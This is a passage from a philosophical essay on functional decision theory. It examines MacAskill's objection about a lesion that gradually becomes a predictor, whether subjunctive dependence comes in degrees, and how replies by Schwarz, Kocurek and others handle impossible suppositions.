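All of this assumes that the other readers' choices vary with the output of the agent's procedure. A fairy tale could produce a correlation by teaching them a rule, such as never to leave money on the table, which each of them now applies to the boxes. They would then be carrying out roughly the same computation, and Demski's conclusion would follow. Or it could produce one just by making them all a little greedier. In that case it resembles the smoking lesion, and an agent who supposes that her procedure returned "one-box" has no reason to suppose that the others also resisted their greed. Demski suggests that the explanation for the regularity is plausibly partly logical and partly causal, but doesn't specify how an agent would separate the two.

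The predictor must also have got the base rate from people in a situation similar to the agent's. If earlier Scots knew only that the predictor was usually right, while the agent knows that the predictor goes by nationality, they faced a different problem from hers. Her procedure could return "two-box" for her problem even if it didn't for theirs.

### Scots who follow FDT

Some of MacAskill's readers wondered what would happen if Scots one-boxed because they followed FDT, and one thought FDT might then recommend one-boxing after all. The case for pragmatic FDT reaches the opposite conclusion. If the predictor rewards people for using a certain algorithm, whatever that algorithm outputs, a Scot who one-boxes is overestimating the predictor's intelligence. Once the Scots realise this, they will all take both boxes, and each will leave with $1,001,000.

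Both answers can be right, because they assume different predictors. Suppose 90% of Scots follow FDT and the other 10% follow CDT. If the predictor always fills the box for Scots, FDT recommends two-boxing, and she will be wrong about every one of them. But suppose she fills it only if most Scots one-box in this problem, which she finds out by studying FDT or by watching other Scots play. If FDT returned "two-box", nearly everyone in Scotland would two-box and the box would be empty. So *d* is 1, and an FDT agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The CDT minority take both boxes and receive $1,001,000 each, because the FDT majority's one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box for all Scots.

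The same distinction applies to the gene. If the predictor always leaves the box empty for carriers, their choices make no difference to her forecast. But suppose she learned from earlier games that carriers two-box, and the gene gives all carriers the same decision procedure. If that procedure had chosen one box instead, she would have learned that carriers one-box and would now fill the box for them. In that case, an agent who knows they carry the gene should take one box, even though the predictor has looked only at their DNA.

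## Cases between a lesion and a predictor

Small details of how a predictor uses someone's DNA can determine whether its forecast depends on her decision. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that this is a defect in FDT. He says the theory treats statistical regularities very differently from predictions, although there is no sharp line between them, so a tiny change in the world could change what an agent ought to do. He gives two versions of the objection.

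### An inspector who checks for the lesion

Suppose some physical condition, which MacAskill calls S, makes people tend to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Nobody predicts anything, S works much like the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that an inspector looks at S and puts the money in the box if she sees that S will make the agent one-box. MacAskill presumes that an FDT agent would now take one box, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much. He also imagines inspectors who understand only part of what they are doing, or none of it, and says FDT's advice would have to switch suddenly at some level of sophistication.

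Vaniver replies, in a comment on the critique, that adding the inspector changes nothing. In the simplest graph Vaniver can draw, S is upstream of the decision whether or not anyone looks at it. The agent can't control S, so *d* is zero and she takes both boxes, with or without the inspector.

Heighn makes a similar reply in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 5*. The blogger omnizoid had defended MacAskill by saying that the inspector looks at the agent's brain, and Heighn answers that she looks only at the lesion. Heighn grants that if the inspector could infer the agent's whole decision procedure from S, she could run it herself, and her forecast would depend on it. But Heighn calls this assumption "pretty absurd" for a lesion and adds that it would turn the case into Newcomb's problem.

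The assumption is less absurd if S is richer, such as a complete map of the agent's brain made last week. An inspector could compare the map with the brains of earlier players and look up what most of the similar ones did, or she could calculate what this particular brain will do when it faces the boxes. The map is the same and comes before the decision either way. But a different output from the agent's procedure would have meant a different forecast if she calculates, and not if she relies on the earlier players, unless they shared the agent's procedure.

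A machine could do the calculation as well as a person could, so MacAskill is wrong to think that FDT responds to the mere presence of a second agent. But there may be many methods between looking up an answer and calculating it, and the other version of his objection concerns those.

### A lesion that turns into a predictor

MacAskill imagines a long sequence of Newcomb problems in which S, the process that determines what is in the opaque box, gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the sequence and one box at the end, so it must give different advice in two neighbouring cases that are physically almost identical. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

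Demski replies that any theory of expected value has abrupt switches in what it recommends. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, an agent should choose the second, though a very small change in either value could reverse the advice. Vaniver gives the example of a traveller who chooses between two hotels by price. If the cheaper hotel raises its price by a tiny amount each day, she will one day switch to the other.

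Pragmatic FDT's advice changes more than once as the predictor grows more capable. It recommends taking two boxes against a predictor who looks only at nationality, one box against a predictor who simulates the agent, and two boxes again if the agent can tell that she isn't in the simulation. The defence of pragmatic FDT accepts each switch on the grounds that it happens where a usable mapping appears or changes.

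The hotel example works because the prices are equal when the traveller switches, so she loses only a few pennies if she switches a day early or late. The reply therefore succeeds only if the FDT agent also has almost nothing to lose by choosing wrongly near the point where FDT's advice changes. That depends on how *d* behaves along MacAskill's sequence.

### Two kinds of jump

The table below shows five cases from such a sequence. The prize in the opaque box is $2,000, so the expected gain from one-boxing ("Gain") is *d* × $2,000 − $1,000, and an FDT agent should one-box if *d* is above 0.5. If dependence is graded, a model that is roughly right about the agent's procedure depends on it to some degree, but if dependence is all or nothing, only an exact copy does.

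| What decides whether the opaque box is full | Graded *d* | Gain | All-or-nothing *d* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S trips a switch | 0 | −$1,000 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| An inspector looks for S | 0 | −$1,000 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| The inspector runs a rough model of the agent, which matches her answer 65% of the time | 0.3 | −$400 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| The inspector runs a model that matches her answer 99.9% of the time | 0.998 | $996 | 0 | −$1,000 |
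| The inspector runs an exact copy of her procedure | 1 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |

Graded dependence lets us fill in the gaps between the rows smoothly. The inspector could begin by running the rough model for one person in a thousand and checking S for everyone else, then use the model more and more often. After that, she could improve it a little at a time. When the model matches the agent 75% of the time, *d* is 0.5 and the agent is indifferent. At 75.1%, the agent should take one box, but taking both loses only $4 on average. This is the same as the hotel case, and Demski and Vaniver's reply fully answers it.

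If dependence is all-or-nothing, removing the last small error from the model makes *d* itself jump from 0 to 1. One-boxing then goes from an expected loss of $1,000 to an expected gain of $1,000, or of $999,000 with the usual prize. The traveller faces no such jump, and MacAskill's objection still holds.

Demski also points out that a tiny physical change can alter CDT's advice by altering the causal structure of a problem. His example is a small adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent will face, but the coin's odds change smoothly, so CDT's expected values do too. A closer parallel is a sensor that fills the box if the agent is going to take only one. If the sensor detects her hand just after she starts to reach, a CDT agent takes one box. If it reads her brain just before she decides, she takes both. Moving the detection a few milliseconds earlier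 therefore changes CDT's estimate of the gain from one-boxing by the whole prize.

So a jump of this size isn't unique to FDT. But a CDT agent can at least say what has changed, since her act affects the box in one case and not in the other. If dependence is all or nothing, FDT's defenders have to explain why an exact copy creates it and a 99.9% accurate model creates none.

Yudkowsky and Soares want subjunctive dependence to come in degrees, since they claim that a flawed model only weakens the connection. But they define it as two systems computing the same function, which suggests an all-or-nothing relation, because two functions are either the same or different. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms and an account of logically impossible suppositions. The value of *d* at each step depends on both.

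### Supposing the impossible

To find *d*, an agent compares the chance of a full box under two suppositions about what her procedure returns. At least one of these suppositions is impossible in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of what else would be different under such a supposition.

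MacAskill tries to take the supposition literally. In the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines either that all of mathematics is different or that every statement is true, because everything follows from a contradiction. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thinks such a world would probably have no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. He also worries that if some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, supposing a different output might change the economy as well as the forecast. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result.

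Schwarz raises a related problem about proof. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, for example that there is a largest prime number, and they accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, including contradictions. An FDT agent who reasoned this way could conclude that if her procedure returned "two-box", the box would be full, that it would be empty, and that it would contain a round square, so *d* would have no definite value.

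He also doubts that her probabilities would still obey the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes that her procedure returns "two-box". But if the procedure in fact returns "one-box", those axioms imply that it does, so she would be certain of the axioms and certain that something they imply is false. Her probabilities would then be incoherent and couldn't serve as the weights in an expected value.

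Some defenders of FDT reply that CDT has the same problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function still returns what it did before, which is also impossible. Schwarz rejects this description, saying that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we naturally imagine that her decision function told her to. Demski argued that physical suppositions are ultimately mathematical because physics is mathematics. He withdrew the argument after a reader answered that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. So FDT has a difficulty that CDT probably doesn't share.

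### A different procedure in place of a different output

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition is ordinary.

The choice between the two suppositions can change the recommended act. In an example of Schwarz's, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man might never have been born. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. If he supposes only that he is the kind of person who declines, his father's choice stays the same, and he can decline without threatening his own existence.

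Kocurek develops this alternative in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, though he is a causal decision theorist and accepts FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument. He points out that "the agent's procedure" is ambiguous in the same way as "the tallest person in the room". "If the tallest person in the room were a woman" can mean that somebody else is the tallest, or that the man who is actually the tallest is a woman. Similarly, we can suppose that the agent has some procedure that returns "one-box", or that the function she actually uses returns something it doesn't. Only the second supposition is impossible. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their decisions, so Kocurek thinks the impossible supposition is rarely relevant to them. He argues that the possible one still supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the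 smoking lesion and staying in Damascus.

Dependence seems to come in degrees here. If the inspector's model predicts the procedures the agent might have had with 65% accuracy, whichever answer they return, *d* is 0.3. Researchers could measure *d* by giving a computer program different procedures and recording the inspector's forecasts, which is close to Casper's test of rewriting the agent's code before she enters the world. S was there before the procedure and stays fixed when the procedure changes, so *d* is zero in the first two rows of the table.

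On the other hand, the ordinary supposition does not explain one of Yudkowsky and Soares's leading examples. If a calculator on Earth had worked by a different rule, the alien calculator on the far side of the universe would still have displayed the same sums. Likewise, a twin who developed independently would not have chosen differently if the agent had been given another procedure. The ordinary supposition suits a predictor who has examined the agent, but not a duplicate who has had no contact with her.

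It also fails for agents who are certain which function they use. Kocurek mentions a person who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The most important example is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, since FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start. If an agent is certain that it would still be running the same function even if its output were different, it can't avoid the impossible supposition.

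For these agents, Kocurek treats the supposition as a change in what words mean. He first answers Schwarz's worry about probability. Intuitionist logicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. One of them might not be certain of "A or not A", but a theorist can still describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as he doesn't confuse her "not" with his own. Similarly, an agent who supposes something impossible considers other interpretations of her terms that make the supposition true, and asks whether the box would be full under them.

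There are far too many possible interpretations for an agent to consider, so she considers only the reasonable ones. Kocurek admits that what counts as reasonable depends on the context and that his account is incomplete. The account doesn't determine whether dependence is graded. If every reasonable reinterpretation changes only the agent's own procedure, the 99.9% model stays the same and *d* is zero. If some also change the model, *d* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much weight she gives them. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which assumptions earn them the most in typical situations, though he would prefer an explanation of how they should judge those assumptions.

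### Near-copies

The post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the usual formulation of FDT makes dependence all or nothing. No real agent can carry out FDT perfectly. Two agents who try will take different shortcuts, perhaps because one has more computing power, so their procedures will differ slightly. When one agent supposes a different output for her own procedure, the other's procedure stays fixed, because neither is downstream of the other. Each therefore defects in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they would nearly always have made the same choice. The post considers the chance that both use exactly the same approximation too small to help, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory.

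The same reasoning could affect Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent takes one box if the predictor runs a perfect simulation, but she might take both if the predictor is only a very good psychologist. The post allows, however, that when a predictor sets out to approximate this agent in particular, the predictor's model depends on her decision procedure, which gives her a good reason to take one box.

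That exception has an odd consequence for the fourth row of the table. Suppose two inspectors have identical 99.9% models, but one made hers by studying the agent and the other wrote hers without having heard of the agent. On this view, *d* could be close to 1 with the first inspector and zero with the second. Yet the alien calculator is supposed to show that exact copies can create dependence without any such history.

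The post's own solution replaces the supposition with a conditional probability. The agent asks how likely the other is to cooperate given that her own procedure returns "cooperate", so a near-copy counts almost as much as an exact one. This makes dependence graded, but it also makes S count, and would do the same for the gene for two-boxing. If S matches people's choices closely enough, an agent who doesn't know whether she has it will take one box even in the first two rows. MacAskill's sequence then no longer goes from a lesion that has no effect on FDT's recommendation to a predictor that does, but only because the agent no longer distinguishes between them.

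In a forum comment, Johannes Treutlein suggests another reason the connection can come in degrees. He imagines an oracle that can tell, for any two fully specified algorithms and situations, which combinations of outputs are possible. The algorithms are always either logically identical or not. But an agent is usually unsure what the other algorithm is, what situation it is in, or what the oracle would say, so her estimate of the connection can vary smoothly with her confidence. An agent who thinks there is a 40% chance that the inspector has an exact copy, and a 60% chance that he has a near-copy, has a *d* of 0.4.

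This removes the jump for anyone who is uncertain, but not for an agent who knows exactly how the inspector's model works. Treutlein also recognises the less welcome possibility that humans might never correlate with anything, because no person is likely to meet an exact copy of herself. FDT would then recommend that people take two boxes in almost every realistic version of Newcomb's problem, even when the predictor is excellent.

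### What an agent could infer

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's critique of FDT proposed a more practical test. The agent assumes that her source code, run on her present input, returns "one-box", and sees what she can infer about the forecast, then does the same for "two-box". She doesn't need to decide whether two algorithms are really the same. A foreign calculator that adds minus signs passes the test because she can infer one calculator's display from the other's.

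The commenter's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. Their programming languages are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. If the first program cooperates, it reaches that choice by some sequence of steps. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives an equally valid sequence for a program in the blue room, and translating the code doesn't change what it does. So if the first program cooperates, the second must too. The agent can work this out before she knows what she will choose. As with Drescher's predictor, the test doesn't help once she has calculated the other program's answer.

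The commenter says that the test doesn't rely on statistical correlation, which is true in this example because every step is a proof. If the agent may use only proofs, the test correctly excludes S, since she can't prove anything about her arteries by assuming that her code returns "one-box". But she usually can't prove that a 99.9% model agrees with her either, because it might be wrong about exactly this problem. Dependence is then all or nothing, and *d* jumps when the model becomes good enough for her to prove that it agrees with her.

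If she may also use probable inferences, the model gives her a *d* of 0.998, but she can also infer that she probably has S. A possible compromise is to allow probable inferences only from one mathematical fact to another. The outputs of her procedure and the model on this input are mathematical facts, but whether she has S is not. Dependence would then be graded for models and zero for lesions, as FDT's defenders want.

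People already assign probabilities in mathematics under suppositions that may be impossible. Another commenter gave the example of tests for prime numbers. In one common test, a number that is not prime has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round. If a number passes ten rounds, we reason that it would have had less than a one in a million chance of doing so if it were not prime. People accept this reasoning even though the supposition is impossible if the number is prime.

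The probability in the prime test comes from the random numbers it uses in each round, but an inspector's model may involve no randomness. When we say that the model matches the agent 65% of the time, we treat her present problem as a typical member of some larger class of problems. Suppose the model matches her on 65% of all decisions but on 95% of those that involve predictors. Then *d* is 0.3 if she uses the first class and 0.9 if she uses the second, so one-boxing for the $2,000 prize loses her $400 on average in the first case and gains her $800 in the second.
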